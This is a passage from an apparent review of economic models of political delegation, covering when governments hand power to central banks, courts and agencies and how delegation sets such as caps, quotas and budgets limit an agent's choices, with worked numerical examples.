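More polarization makes stricter rules attractive in this model, provided the more ambitious party is likely enough to win. When the parties are equally likely to win, any increase in polarization has this effect. In the paper's numerical example, where the parties' targets are 0 and 10%, a binding rule is better than full discretion if each party is equally likely to win, but discretion is slightly better if the ambitious party has only a 10% chance.

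The model supports the link between polarization and binding a successor, but it cannot show that governments bind successors too much, because it has no separate benchmark for society. Its two parties also always prefer the same regime, since a rival's expansive policy hurts both equally. But in the two-party example above, the government insures itself largely at the rival's expense.

Polarization makes delegation more attractive as insurance only when the government trusts the agent. A governing party in the example that could only appoint an agent from its rival's side would lose 16 + 3t and would never delegate. This may explain why actual legislatures, which seem at first to contradict the model, delegate less when partisan conflict is high, for instance under divided government, according to the literature review in *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025). In the United States, delegating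 under divided government can mean handing authority to agencies led by the other party's president.

### Unequal chances

A government that expects to lose wants to delegate for longer, as insurance. In the example, a governing party with a 30% chance of winning each election wants to delegate for eight periods, and one with a 70% chance wants four. Society wants one period in both cases. If the party's chance is 10%, it wants ten periods, while society wants none because election results are nearly certain and the agent adds little predictability. The excess delegation disappears only when the government has about a 94% chance of winning and does not want to delegate at all.

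De Figueiredo reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which two groups compete for power indefinitely. When each group first takes office, it can insulate its programme so that it survives forever, but this makes the programme less effective. If the loss of effectiveness is small, both groups insulate, and if it is very large, neither does. In between, only the group with poor electoral prospects insulates. A group that expects to win one election in five will accept a less effective programme because it lasts, whereas a group that expects to win four in five would rather keep a more effective one and risk occasional interruptions.

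De Figueiredo points out that Moe's main examples, the environmentalists behind the Environmental Protection Agency and the consumer groups behind the Consumer Product Safety Commission, were usually shut out of power. Moe did not ask what big business would have done in their place. If only weak groups insulate their programmes from political control, only their programmes become less effective as a result, and the poor results may seem to confirm that these groups govern badly.

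When the chances of winning elections are unequal, the government and society also disagree about how long to delegate to a neutral agent. If the agent is at the median and the government has a 30% chance of winning, the government wants to delegate for five periods and society wants three. With a 70% chance, the government delegates too little, wanting only one period while society still wants three, because it expects elections to produce policy it likes better than the agent's. The two agree only if the agent's ideal point matches the average policy that elections would have produced. For a government with a 70% chance, that point is 0.8 units to its own side of the median.

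### An agent who keeps up

The example also assumes that the agent's ideal point never moves. If it starts at the governing party's ideal point but then follows the public's drift, delegation no longer makes policy less adaptable. The government gains 10 per period and society gains 2, however long the term, so both want the agent to stay indefinitely. Society gains even though the agent is biased, because it prefers a steady bias of 2 units to one that switches sides.

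An elected government may be slower to adapt than the agent. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, a legislature that needs more than a simple majority cannot easily change policy as circumstances change. Delegation overcomes this gridlock, so it makes policy more adaptable rather than less. The trade-off in the two-party example is sharpest where a new government can change policy at once, as a British government with a solid majority often can.

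### If the next government can repeal the grant

So far the rival has had to keep the agent until the term ends. Suppose instead that the rival can freely repeal the grant. It will do so the first time it wins, so the agent makes decisions only while the governing party is winning, which is when the party needs an agent least. Delegation then gives the party no insurance against losing power, and the agent still ignores changes in the party's preferences. The party's expected loss in the first period rises from 11.5 without delegation to 12.25 with it, so the government doesn't delegate. Free repeal prevents the excessive delegation, but it also prevents the single period of delegation that society would have liked.

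Making repeal costly partly protects the grant. In the example, a rival that wins the first election expects to gain 77.5 over the six periods by repealing the grant, so only a very large cost would deter it. By the last period, a cost of 25 is enough. An agent can also avoid being overruled if it makes concessions first, a result Hefeker takes from earlier work by Susanne Lohmann.

Moe and a co-author, as summarised by de Figueiredo, thought that the difficulty of repeal depends on the constitution. In the United States, opponents can block a new law at so many points that an agency's founding statute is hard to undo. In a parliamentary system, whoever governs can legislate, so insulating an agency by statute achieves very little. Pond, in *Biased politicians and independent agencies*, is sceptical about legal obstacles more generally. Pond argues that the procedure for reforming an agency,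 even a supposedly independent one, is seldom onerous, and suggests that an informational cost deters reform instead.

Something seems to deter governments from taking back authority they have delegated. *Delegation and Lobbying* reports that legislatures rarely take back discretion they have granted, although *Reversing delegation* (Thatcher, 2022) describes elected officials who have challenged independent bodies and sometimes tried to reclaim powers from them.

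One explanation for this restraint requires no legal protection. De Figueiredo studies a version of the two-group contest in which neither group can insulate anything. A group gets 1 in a period when only its own programme is running, 0 when only its rival's is, and some amount in between when both are. Whoever holds power can abolish the other's programme, but after one abolition neither group ever spares the other's again. Sparing it is worthwhile for a group if

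value of both programmes running ≥ 1 − d + d × (the group's chance of winning)

where d is how much the group values the next period relative to this one. If d is 0.9 and the odds are even, the two programmes together need to give each group at least 0.55. If one group wins 80% of the time, that group needs 0.82, because it has less to fear from retaliation. De Figueiredo therefore finds, contrary to Moe, that mutual restraint is easiest to sustain when elections are closest. Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, offers a related account of independent courts, as a way for risk-averse parties to enforce restraint on each other.

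But this kind of restraint requires an arrangement that both sides value. In the two-party example, the rival loses in every period under the government's partisan agent, so it has no reason to keep that agent for its own sake. A neutral agent benefits both parties for three periods. If repeal is easy, the agents who last should therefore tend to be those near the middle, where over-delegation is also least likely. The *Bank of England Act 1998* has survived several changes of government in a parliamentary system, which fits this reasoning better than partisan insurance does. A single case can't rule out other explanations, including Nigel Lawson's expectation that markets would react badly to a repeal.

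### What Hefeker sets aside

Hefeker leaves out the time-inconsistency problem (Rogoff's temptation to inflate) because it is arguably less relevant to other delegation decisions, such as those involving courts. The omission matters for central banks. If delegation also saved both society and the government 6 per period by removing that temptation, society's preferred term in the example would rise from one period to five, and the government's from six to ten. The government would still want too long a term. But a six-period term, which was far too long in the original example, would now be only one period longer than society wants.

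Hefeker also assumes that a government that keeps a decision can fully control the civil servants who carry it out. Hefeker's reason is that only the difference in control between keeping the decision and delegating it affects the government's choice. If civil servants are hard to control, keeping the decision is less attractive than in the model.

A further difficulty is that the parties' chances of winning may depend on how closely they follow changes in society's preferences. Hefeker observes that the parties' behaviour would then converge, and in the two-party example less polarization means a smaller excess. A government might also use the appointment itself to win votes. Dziuda and Pflueger model this possibility by extending Rogoff's account of monetary policy to include voters who judge a government's competence. A government that appoints an agent to win the election could well choose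 a different kind of agent than a government insuring itself against defeat would.

Hefeker also questions whether society can make the choice at all, citing work on governments that have handed powers to independent regulators, apparently without directly involving voters. In the example, society's preferred term of one period is only a standard of comparison, because the median voter never gets to choose it.

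If voters could choose, they might prefer to set policy themselves each period. The median voter would then lose only 1.5t, less than under either the agent or the parties. This calculation assumes that voters know which policy serves them, whereas politicians are better informed in Schultz's model in *Information, polarization and delegation in democracy*. In that model, direct democracy is best when voters face little uncertainty about the state of the world and the future electorate's preferences, and when they expect high polarization. A government in the two-party example also most wants its own agent when polarization is high.

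## Other models of whether politicians delegate the right tasks

In Hefeker's model, the government delegates too much because an independent agent protects it from its rival. Politicians may also hand over a task to avoid blame for it, or keep one because it brings in votes and donations. Models built on these motives differ on which way governments err, and in several of them governments delegate too little.

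### Votes and reputations

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini assume that a policy's result depends on the policymaker's ability and effort. Nobody can observe the two separately, and policymakers choose their effort before they know how able they are. Bureaucrats want to look competent because a good reputation leads to better jobs or a place in history. Politicians want re-election, and they win it if the result is at least as good as voters would expect from an average replacement.

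A bureaucrat's reputation therefore gains from any improvement in the result, while a politician gains nothing from doing better than necessary to win. If people differ little in ability, a bit more effort can easily decide an election, so politicians work hard. If they differ a lot, the result depends mostly on the politician's ability, and effort affects the vote less. Suppose effort a has disutility a²/2 and both kinds of reward are scaled to 1. The bureaucrat's effort is then 1 and the politician's is about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of ability. Bureaucrats work harder when σ is above 0.4, which favours giving them technical tasks that few people can do well.

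Uncertainty about what the public will want later favours politicians, because a bureaucrat's mission is written in advance and can't depend on how the public's wishes turn out. Suppose there are two possible goals, and a 60% chance that the public will want the first. A bureaucrat told to pursue the first goal puts no effort into the second, so all of the effort is wasted 40% of the time. A politician waits to see what voters want. If voters don't mind risk, the politician is the better choice even with a little over 60% of the bureaucrat's effort. Voters who dislike risk would accept even less. If the public's wishes were certain, the politician would have to work as hard as the bureaucrat to be as good a choice.

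Alesina and Tabellini suggest letting politicians set the goal and bureaucrats choose how to reach it. Britain does this with monetary policy, where the government sets an inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. The more often and more precisely the government redefines the goal, the less independent the bureaucrat is.

### What politicians keep for themselves

The allocation of tasks described above is the one that would be best for society, but in practice politicians choose what to delegate. Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, use the same framework to study that choice. If voters are indifferent to risk and a task involves no redistribution, an incumbent has an even chance of re-election whether or not they delegate it. Voters may see that an incumbent has delegated the wrong tasks, but electing a challenger wouldn't help because the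 challenger would do the same. Voters therefore judge incumbents only on the tasks they kept. As a result, politicians delegate tasks that require hard work and keep those that bring them private benefits.

They also have a reason to keep several tasks at once. Voters have one vote to judge everything an incumbent does, so a success in one area can make up for a failure in another. This weakens the incentive to work. With the cost of effort used above, a politician with two tasks puts about 29% less effort into each than a politician with one. If the two tasks require exactly the same ability, the reduction is 50%.

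In the 2004 paper, Alesina and Tabellini concluded that politicians delegate extensively to bureaucrats they control, who do the work while the politicians keep the benefits, but delegate too little to independent bureaucrats. A year later, they argued that the important question is whether governments delegate the right things, rather than whether they delegate too much or too little.

Politicians in the model always keep the task of redistribution. Suppose there are three voters, and the government is expected to have 12 units of benefits to divide among them. Nobody knows whom the challenger would favour, so each voter expects 4 from a change of government. The incumbent gives half to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Those two will vote for the incumbent as long as each gets at least 4, a total of only 8. An incumbent can therefore win with a result a third worse than voters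 expect from the average politician. This advantage depends on voters trusting the incumbent to keep favouring the same people. If the two favoured voters were sure that the challenger would favour them too, the incumbent would need the full 12.

Society's interest is less clear here. A bureaucrat instructed to divide the benefits equally would serve voters well, but such instructions are hard to write for anything as complicated as a welfare state. Alesina and Tabellini therefore think taking broad redistribution away from politicians is risky, but see a good case for delegating narrower parts of fiscal policy, such as detailed tax provisions.

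Politicians' interests conflict with society's more directly when a small group has a lot at stake. An industry can legally donate to a politician's campaign, but it would have to bribe a bureaucrat. Where courts punish bribery, society does better if bureaucrats make such decisions, but politicians would rather keep them for the donations. In the 2005 paper, how much politicians gain by keeping a task depends on the number of lobbies. A single powerful lobby can keep most of the gains from any deal, which leaves the politician little reason to keep the task. Politicians get more when rival industries compete for favours, which may be why they tend to keep trade policy but are more willing to delegate the regulation of a single industry.

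### Handing over the risky tasks

If voters dislike risk, what a politician delegates does affect the election. When a politician keeps a safe task, in which luck plays no part, the result reveals the politician's ability. Cautious voters will choose someone they know to be slightly below average over a challenger who could be much worse, so the incumbent has a better than even chance of winning. In a risky task, luck makes it harder for voters to judge the incumbent's ability, so this advantage shrinks. Politicians therefore have an electoral reason to delegate risky tasks.

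Politicians don't always delegate the risky task and keep the safe one. Voters can tell exactly how well a politician has done a safe task, so the politician can't hide laziness and has to work harder. Keeping the safe task therefore brings more votes but fewer private benefits.

Delegating a task protects politicians from blame only if they give up all control over it. Otherwise voters still hold them responsible for failures, so they have little to gain by delegating part of it. Alesina and Tabellini think this may explain why governments delegate monetary policy, which is risky and can be handed over completely, but not technical parts of fiscal policy, even though society might benefit from delegating both.

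### Long contracts and public opinion

Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2005), in *Dynamic Incentives and the Optimal Delegation of Political Power*, assume that politicians, bureaucrats and everyone else have the same preferences about policy, and that only elections make politicians behave differently from bureaucrats.

In each of two periods, an official must forecast an economic shock and choose a policy to suit it. Without ability or effort, the official would be right half the time. Ability and effort both improve the odds, and effort in the first period also improves the second forecast if the same person is still in the job. A newly elected politician can keep the task and face an election between the two periods, or give it to a technocrat, whom nobody can dismiss before the second period ends.

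The technocrat has a good reason to learn the job early, because the experience is certain to be useful later. If α measures how burdensome effort is and β how much of the first period's effort carries over to the second, the technocrat's effort is (1 + β)/α in the first period and 1/α in the second. A politician may lose the election and never use the experience, although the hope of staying in office also encourages effort.

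Delegation may leave society stuck with an incompetent technocrat, whereas voters can replace a politician whose first forecast was wrong. In Eggertsson and Le Borgne's numerical example, first-period effort raises the chance of a correct forecast by 2 percentage points for a technocrat and by about 1.8 for a politician. When a good official is 20 percentage points more likely to be right than a poor one, both arrangements lead to about 0.75 mistakes over the two periods. When the difference is 40 points, elections lead to 0.52 mistakes and delegation to 0.55. Delegation works best when candidates' ability is easy to check in advance and the job takes a long time to learn.

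Technocrats have a further advantage when the public has its own forecast, which is less accurate than the official's. A politician who follows public opinion and turns out to be wrong has made the same mistake as everyone else, so voters learn nothing about the politician's judgement. They re-elect the incumbent, who has some experience. A technocrat has no election to win, so can use the better forecast. Whenever a politician would follow public opinion, society is better off delegating. But when the benefits of office are large, politicians are more tempted both to follow public opinion and to keep the task, so governments delegate too little.

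Eggertsson and Le Borgne also conclude that society always benefits when politicians delegate, because a politician who gives up some of the benefits of office must expect better policy in return. However, their condition for this result is too weak. It requires only that the politician's reward for delegating be smaller than the benefits of two full periods in charge, but a politician who keeps the task gets the second period only by winning the election. One who might well lose could prefer a smaller but certain reward for delegating, even if policy gets worse. The conclusion holds if the reward is also smaller than what the politician could expect from keeping the task.

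Following public opinion is a strength of politicians in Alesina and Tabellini's model, where the public really does want something new, but a weakness in this one, where the public always wants the same thing and is only guessing about the facts. The case for delegating more therefore depends on why opinion on the subject changes. If people's goals change, as they may in foreign policy, an independent official could end up pursuing something nobody wants any more. Ignoring public opinion does much less harm when people are mostly reacting to the latest news about the economy.

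### When voters and parties are both hard to predict

Schultz includes both kinds of change in *Information, polarization and delegation in democracy*. Society chooses a constitution before it knows the facts, future voters' wishes or how polarized the parties will be, and only politicians later learn the facts. Parties adjust their policies to new facts less than informed voters would.

Schultz compares three systems in a two-period model. Under direct democracy, voters choose the policy each period. Under representative democracy, they elect a party and can replace it after one period. The third system, an independent agency, is in effect a party that voters elect once and can't remove.

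To compare direct democracy with an agency under these assumptions, suppose new facts shift the best policy with a variance of 4, the median voter's position varies around the centre with a variance of 1, and parties respond to only half of any change in the facts. Under direct democracy, a voter at the centre loses 5 per period: 4 because policy ignores the facts and 1 because the median voter moves. Under an agency, the voter loses only 1 because policy responds too little to the facts, plus the square of the party's distance from the centre. The agency is therefore better only if the parties are less than 2 units from the centre.

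Representative democracy lets voters change party if the first period's policy reveals that the facts favour the other side. This is valuable when the facts are very uncertain. But a governing party wants voters to believe that the facts favour its own side, so it chooses a more extreme policy than it otherwise would. This distortion worsens as the parties become more polarized, so the best system can change from representative democracy to an independent agency, and then to direct democracy.

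Uncertainty about future voters counts against direct democracy because Schultz measures welfare by the preferences people have when they choose the constitution. Their positions relative to the facts stay fixed, so they lose if someone with a different position becomes the median voter, much as in the ex-ante measure used by Gersbach, Jackson and Tejada. Schultz doesn't model a government with its own interest in the constitution, so the model provides a standard for judging how much governments delegate but doesn't predict whether they delegate too much.

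### How often a court seat should become vacant

Governments may also get the length of appointments wrong. In *Policymaking and Appointments under Electoral and Judicial Constraints*, by Bils, Judd and Smith, a president appoints a judge before an election, and the judge may no longer be in office after it. A high chance of a vacancy corresponds to short terms.

The following numbers illustrate their model. The president leans right, but voters don't know how far. A moderate president wants policy at 1 and an extremist wants it at 4. The challenger leans left and wants policy at −1 if moderate and −4 if extremist. Each has a one in four chance of being an extremist. The median voter is at 0, and everyone's loss is the distance between policy and their ideal point. A judge strikes down any policy more than 2 units from their own position.

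A president whom the voter knows to be an extremist can still win re-election by appointing a judge who leans towards the other party. A judge at −1 allows policies between −3 and 1. If this judge is certain to stay, the voter loses at most 1 under the president, but expects to lose 1.5 under the challenger, who might move policy to −3.

This reassurance is weaker if the judge might leave, because whoever wins the election would then appoint a friendly judge and do as they liked. The more likely a vacancy is, the further left the president's first appointment has to be. The table assumes that presidents value office enough to make such an appointment.

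| Chance of a vacancy | Position of the judge | Voter's expected loss over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 2.17 |
| 30% | −1.4 | 1.59 |
| About 44% | −2 | 0.77 |
| 70% | No judge is reassuring enough | At least 1.23 |

The best vacancy rate for the voter in this example is about 44%. When vacancies are rarer, the president can reassure the voter by appointing a judge closer to the president's own views, so policy stays further from what the voter wants. When vacancies are more common, no appointment can make a known extremist safe to re-elect, and a second-term extremist is more likely to escape the court's control. A reform that increases turnover, such as a retirement age, can therefore harm voters if turnover is already high enough.

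The best rate also depends on how polarized politicians are. If the proportion of extremists rises from a quarter to a third, the best rate rises to 50%, because voters have more to fear from an unknown challenger. If extremists move from 4 to 5 units away from the voter, the best rate falls to about 37%, because a known extremist becomes harder to accept.

In the corrected paper, Bils and colleagues limit the result to cases where politicians value office highly and at most a third of them are extremists. If extremists are more common and judges tolerate only small deviations, voters may keep gaining as vacancies become rarer, in which case there is no best vacancy rate.

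An extremist who cares less about office behaves more like Hefeker's government. In the example, this president would appoint a judge at 6, who would strike down anything to the left of 4. The president would then lose the election, and the new government would be unable to change policy until a seat became vacant.

Bils and colleagues point to President Eisenhower as a possible example of how elections encourage moderate appointments. Before the 1956 election, Eisenhower appointed William Brennan, a relatively moderate Democrat, to the Supreme Court. After winning, he chose moderately conservative Republicans. This pattern fits the model, but a few appointments by one president can't show how common the behaviour is.

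### Central bankers who are too averse to inflation

An incumbent can also use the choice of a central banker to make a challenger look risky. Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, assume that a less competent government causes higher inflation and unemployment, for instance through badly chosen tariffs. The government appoints a central banker before it knows how competent it will be, and the banker stays on after the next election. By then, voters have worked out the incumbent's competence from unemployment, but they don't know the challenger's, only how much competence varies among politicians.

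If average competence is 0, the lowest level at which an incumbent wins re-election is

D − √(D² + h²σ²)

D is the gap between unemployment under an average government and the level best for society, and σ² is the variance of competence. h is the share of any unexpected shock from the government's competence that the banker allows to affect unemployment. It equals w/(1 + w), where w is the weight the banker puts on inflation relative to unemployment.

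With D and σ both equal to 1, an incumbent needs competence of at least −0.12 to win re-election if w is 1, −0.25 if w is 3, and −0.41 if the banker cares only about inflation. Voters accept a worse incumbent under a stricter banker because the banker keeps inflation lower under an incumbent they know to be weak. The banker would also do less to limit unemployment if the challenger turned out to be incompetent, which makes voting for the challenger riskier.

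An incumbent who wants only to be re-elected would therefore prefer a banker who cares only about inflation. The best banker for society would still give some weight to unemployment, but would be even more conservative than in Rogoff's model, because voters now re-elect some weak governments that make the inflation problem worse. The government therefore chooses a banker who is too strict, although people usually worry that politicians will choose one who is too lenient.

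Dziuda and Pflueger show that the same government can appoint a strict central banker and still demand lower interest rates before an election. A strict banker improves the government's chances of reelection by changing what voters expect after the election, while a hidden burst of inflation just before the vote would reduce unemployment and make the government look more competent. President Reagan's team pressed Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, not to raise rates before the 1982 midterm elections, and Reagan reappointed him the following year.

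The argument wouldn't hold if a government's incompetence only made people spend too much or too little, because the central bank could then offset it completely and the choice of banker wouldn't affect the election. The argument also requires voters to know less about the challenger's competence than about the incumbent's.

Dziuda and Pflueger compare their predictions with 91 national elections in 20 developed countries between 1980 and 1998. They measure how strongly each central bank's legal mandate emphasised price stability in the 1970s. Where the mandate was one standard deviation stronger, the country's leader was 7.5 percentage points more likely to win re-election. The model also implies that governments with direct control over central bank appointments choose stricter bankers and so win more often. The data also support this prediction, but less consistently.

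The 91 elections provide limited information because they include at most 19 different values of the mandate measure. Each country's value stays the same throughout the period, and Belgium and Luxembourg share one. Countries with strong price-stability mandates may also differ in other ways that help incumbents. Controlling for growth, inflation and the government's budget surplus makes little difference to the estimate, but can't rule out other such differences.

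The introduction of the euro in 1999 provides a somewhat better test, because it changed several countries' mandates at once. Leaders' chances of re-election rose more in countries where the mandate strengthened more. But other reforms came with the euro, and Dziuda and Pflueger warn against reading any of their results as causal evidence. They also measure the bank's mandate, not the appointed banker's views, so they can't show directly that governments choose bankers who are stricter than society would want.

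### Benchmarks and errors

The models judge governments by different standards, and only some of them predict an error in the amount of delegation.

| Model | Benchmark | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Alesina and Tabellini | The allocation of tasks that citizens would choose before knowing their place in society | Too little delegation to truly independent officials; politicians hand over risky tasks and keep redistributive ones, whether or not this suits society |
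| Eggertsson and Le Borgne | The welfare of citizens who all have the same preferences | Too little delegation when the benefits of office are large |
| Schultz | The expected welfare of voters when they choose the constitution | No prediction, since no government chooses in its own interest |
| Bils and colleagues | The median voter's welfare | Judges' appointments can be too long or too short |
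| Dziuda and Pflueger | Social welfare, allowing for the banker's effect on elections | A central banker who is too averse to inflation |

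## Models that limit what the agent may do

A government that delegates for a long term can still rule out particular decisions, for example by letting a regulator set fines only up to a maximum. In the models so far, the principal chose who would decide, on which matters and for how long, but left the agent free to choose any policy. In another branch of the theory, the agent and the term are given, and the principal chooses the best delegation set, the range of actions open to the agent.

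### A cap on the agent's choices

The economist Bengt Holmström posed this problem in 1977. The agent observes the state of the world, such as how serious a pollution problem is, but the principal does not. Both want a stronger response to a more serious problem, but the agent has a bias. The principal announces a delegation set, which is the set of permitted actions, and the agent picks the one it likes best. The principal cannot use payments to influence the choice.

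*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) uses the standard case as a running example. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants an action equal to the state, and the agent wants one that is higher by b, where b is known and less than a half. As before, each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one they want. An agent with full discretion always chooses an action that is b too high for the principal, who therefore loses b². A principal who keeps the decision without knowing the state does best to choose 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

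The best delegation set allows everything up to a cap of 1 − b. If b is 0.1, the agent chooses freely when the state is below 0.8 and chooses 0.9 in every higher state. The states above 0.8 average 0.9, so the cap is what the principal would choose if it knew only that the state was above 0.8. A floor would not help, because this agent never wants to go too low.

Below a state of 1 − 2b the principal loses b². In the remaining states, the error runs evenly from b too high to b too low, for an average loss of b²/3. Together these give

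average loss = b² − (4/3)b³

| Agent's bias | Cap at 1 − b | Full discretion | No delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.083 |

The cap hardly matters when the agent's bias is small. At a bias of 0.4, full discretion is almost twice as bad for the principal as no delegation, but delegating with a cap is slightly better than not delegating. The cap raises the bias below which the principal gains from delegating from about 0.29 to 0.5. At a bias of 0.1, it also reduces the variance of decisions from 0.083 to 0.068, so it improves predictability as well as adaptability.

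The principal could also forbid options in the middle of the range. In the standard case this only adds errors, because an agent whose favourite action is forbidden moves to the nearest permitted one, which is higher as often as it is lower. Holmström proved that an unbroken interval is best in this case. According to Ball and Gao, the same holds for other distributions of the state as long as high states do not become rare too quickly. A smaller bias makes this condition easier to meet. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find that the best sets have a different structure when the state can take only a limited number of values. A small reduction in the agent's bias then does not always give it more discretion. As the number of possible states grows, their result approaches Holmström's.

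Forbidding middle actions can also be useful if the agent has to work to learn the state. In Ball and Gao's own model, investigating takes effort and may fail. When the agent's bias is small, the best set excludes the actions around the one the agent would choose in ignorance. An agent who has learned nothing must then pick an action it considers too high or too low, which gives it a reason to investigate. For some levels of required effort, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. The principal and a biased agent would choose different actions in ignorance, so the principal can make ignorance worse for the agent with less harm to itself.

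### When the agent's bias is unknown

The principal must know b to set the cap at 1 − b. Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, study a median voter who writes a constitution without knowing whether future politicians will lean left or right. They assume that the bias averages zero and varies less than the state does. The best constitution then has both a cap and a floor, and the politician chooses freely between them.

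In their example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2, and the bias anywhere between −1 and 1. The best cap is 1.5 and the best floor is −1.5. Voters' average loss, measured in squared distance, is 0.26 with these limits, 0.33 with full discretion and 1.33 if voters set policy without knowing the state. If voters knew that the bias was exactly 1, they would set a cap of 1 and no floor.

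When the voter is more uncertain about the politician's bias, she permits a narrower range of policies. A politician who asks for a policy of 1.8 may have seen a state of 1.8, or may lean to the right and have seen a lower state. The more biases vary, the more likely an extreme request reflects bias, so the voter allows fewer extreme policies. More uncertainty about the state widens the range, because it makes the politician's information more valuable.

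Laussel and Long cite a real example of such a limit, Germany's 2009 constitutional amendment, which barred the federal government from running a structural deficit above 0.35% of GDP except in emergencies. The politicians in their model do not face re-election, so the model fits an official serving a single term better than it fits most elected governments.

### When the agent's reaction to a limit is unknown

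A principal may know exactly what an agent would do without restrictions but not how the agent would respond to one. In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) find that this uncertainty can justify giving the agent more discretion. In their model, the principal judges each delegation set by the worst reaction the agent might have.

If actions lie on a single line, Holmström's interval is still best, because an agent who wants something above the cap will choose the cap, whatever it thinks of the other options. With two or more dimensions, an agent can respond to a limit on one dimension by changing what it does on another.

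Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) illustrate this in slides on the same work with a case where the principal and agent agree on the direction of a change, but the principal wants to go only a fraction as far. Suppose a city manager wants to raise spending on roads by 1 unit and leave parks alone, and the council wants to raise roads by 0.8. Both would want a different mix in other circumstances, which the council doesn't observe. If all mixes were equally likely and the council knew that the manager would respond to a limit by scaling everything back in proportion, it would limit the straight-line distance of the total change to about 0.67.

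In this case, such a manager would raise roads by 0.67, and the council's loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.018. But a manager who considers parks a good substitute for the missing roads might instead add about 0.44 to roads and 0.50 to parks, leaving the council with a loss of 0.37. The limit is harmful when judged by its worst result, and Alonso and colleagues show that no compromise does better. If the principal wants more than half the distance the agent wants, the best rule is full discretion, and if it wants less than half, the best rule is no delegation. Uncertainty therefore gives some agents more freedom than they would otherwise have and others less.

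They also find that a principal who agrees with the agent about enough decisions should not restrict the rest. With squared losses and equally likely states, having more than twelve agreed decisions for every disputed one is enough. Any restriction on a disputed decision could lead the agent to distort the agreed ones.

Laussel and Long advise restricting an unfamiliar agent more, while Alonso and colleagues sometimes advise restricting it less, partly because they assume different objectives. A voter who averages over all possible politicians gives little weight to an unlikely one. If the council averaged in this way, it would accept the limit in the example above as long as the chance of the harmful reaction was below about 6%. If it judged by the worst case instead, it would reject the limit no matter how small that chance was.

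The two models also differ in what the principal knows. Laussel and Long's voter doesn't know what the politician wants, so a limit protects against bad surprises. In *Robust Delegation*, the principal knows what the agent wants, and the limit itself causes the surprise. Someone designing a mandate for an official whose views are obscure is closer to the voter's position. If the official's views are well known but the job involves many connected decisions, the risk that a limit will distort the official's decisions deserves more attention.

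### Quotas and budgets

Worst-case reasoning can also favour strict rules over discretion. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) models a principal who guards against the worst possible agent, and finds that the less the principal knows about the agent's preferences, the stricter the rules should be. The agent in this model makes many similar decisions, so the principal can restrict them as a group.

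A school that worries about lenient or harsh grading can tell a teacher how many of each grade to give, so that the teacher decides only who gets which grade. Teachers who want better students to get higher grades will then rank the class honestly, whether lenient, harsh or fond of extremes. Frankel calls this aligned delegation, because every type of agent behaves as if it shared the principal's preferences.

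A principal that knows more about how agents differ can allow more freedom. Suppose the principal knows that any agent's preferred actions will all differ from its own by the same amount, but doesn't know that amount. The principal can then fix only the total of the actions and let the agent divide it. Take two decisions with states of 0.9 and 0.3 and a budget of 1. An unbiased agent would like actions of 0.9 and 0.3, which exceed the budget by 0.2, so it takes 0.1 off each and chooses 0.8 and 0.2. An agent with a bias of 0.4 would like 1.3 and 0.7, so it takes 0.5 off each and also chooses 0.8 and 0.2.

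The algebra is short. If the action is a, the state is θ and the bias is λ, the agent's payoff is

−(a − θ − λ)² = −(a − θ)² + 2λa + terms the agent cannot affect

The first part on the right is the principal's payoff. When the sum of the actions is fixed, the sum of the 2λa terms is fixed too, so the principal's payoff is the only part left for the agent to maximize.

The table shows what share of the possible gain from delegation each rule achieves when states are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The scale runs from 0% for a principal deciding without information to 100% for one that always gets its ideal action. An agent that sees the states one at a time cannot rank them in advance, so the principal gives it a list of actions and lets it use each one once.

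| Number of decisions | Fixed list, all states seen first | Fixed list, one at a time | Budget, all states seen first | Budget, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 31% | 67% | 39% |

If the agent sees all the states before making ten decisions, a budget achieves 90%, which leaves an average loss of 0.0083 per decision. That is slightly less than the 0.0087 lost with a cap on an agent whose bias is known to be 0.1, and the budget doesn't require the principal to know the bias.

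A budget works badly if agents differ in other ways. A teacher who must keep the class average at a B could give everyone a B. To prevent this, Frankel proposes fixing the spread of the actions as well as their average. If agents might differ in even more complicated ways, the principal should go back to the fixed list. Frankel also assumes that the principal knows how likely different states are and learns nothing later that would make it want to revise the rule.

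### When the principal cannot judge the circumstances

A principal delegating in an unfamiliar field may have no idea which states are likely. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a single decision and an agent with a known upward bias, and looks for the rule with the smallest loss in the worst state.

If the delegation set is fixed, a principal minimizes the worst-case loss by allowing every action between 0 and 1 when the agent's bias, b, is at most 0.5, and by dictating an action of 0.5 when it is larger. Any fixed set that lets the agent respond to the state exposes the principal to the agent's full bias in some state. Capping actions at 1 − b has a worst-case loss of b², the same as full discretion, so a principal who is unsure whether the standard case applies can use the cap without increasing that loss.

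A principal can lower the worst-case loss by picking the delegation set at random. If b is 0.5, every fixed set has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. Suppose the principal instead dictates an action of 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose any action between 0.5 and 1. Dictating works badly when the state is high and discretion works badly when it is low, so randomizing between them lowers the worst-case expected loss to about 0.19.

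The best rule in this case reduces it to about 0.17. The agent may always choose a default action of about 0.41, and may never choose anything between that and about 0.59. A lottery determines whether the agent may also choose from a range above this gap, and how wide that range is. Without the gap, the agent would choose an action slightly above the default in every low state. The benefit of a lottery depends on the agent's bias, b. When b is 0.4, the best lottery lowers the worst loss from 0.16 to 0.13, but when b is 0.1, the improvement is negligible.

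He and colleagues also consider a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent could have. That principal should use the rule for the largest bias, which means treating every agent like the most biased one.

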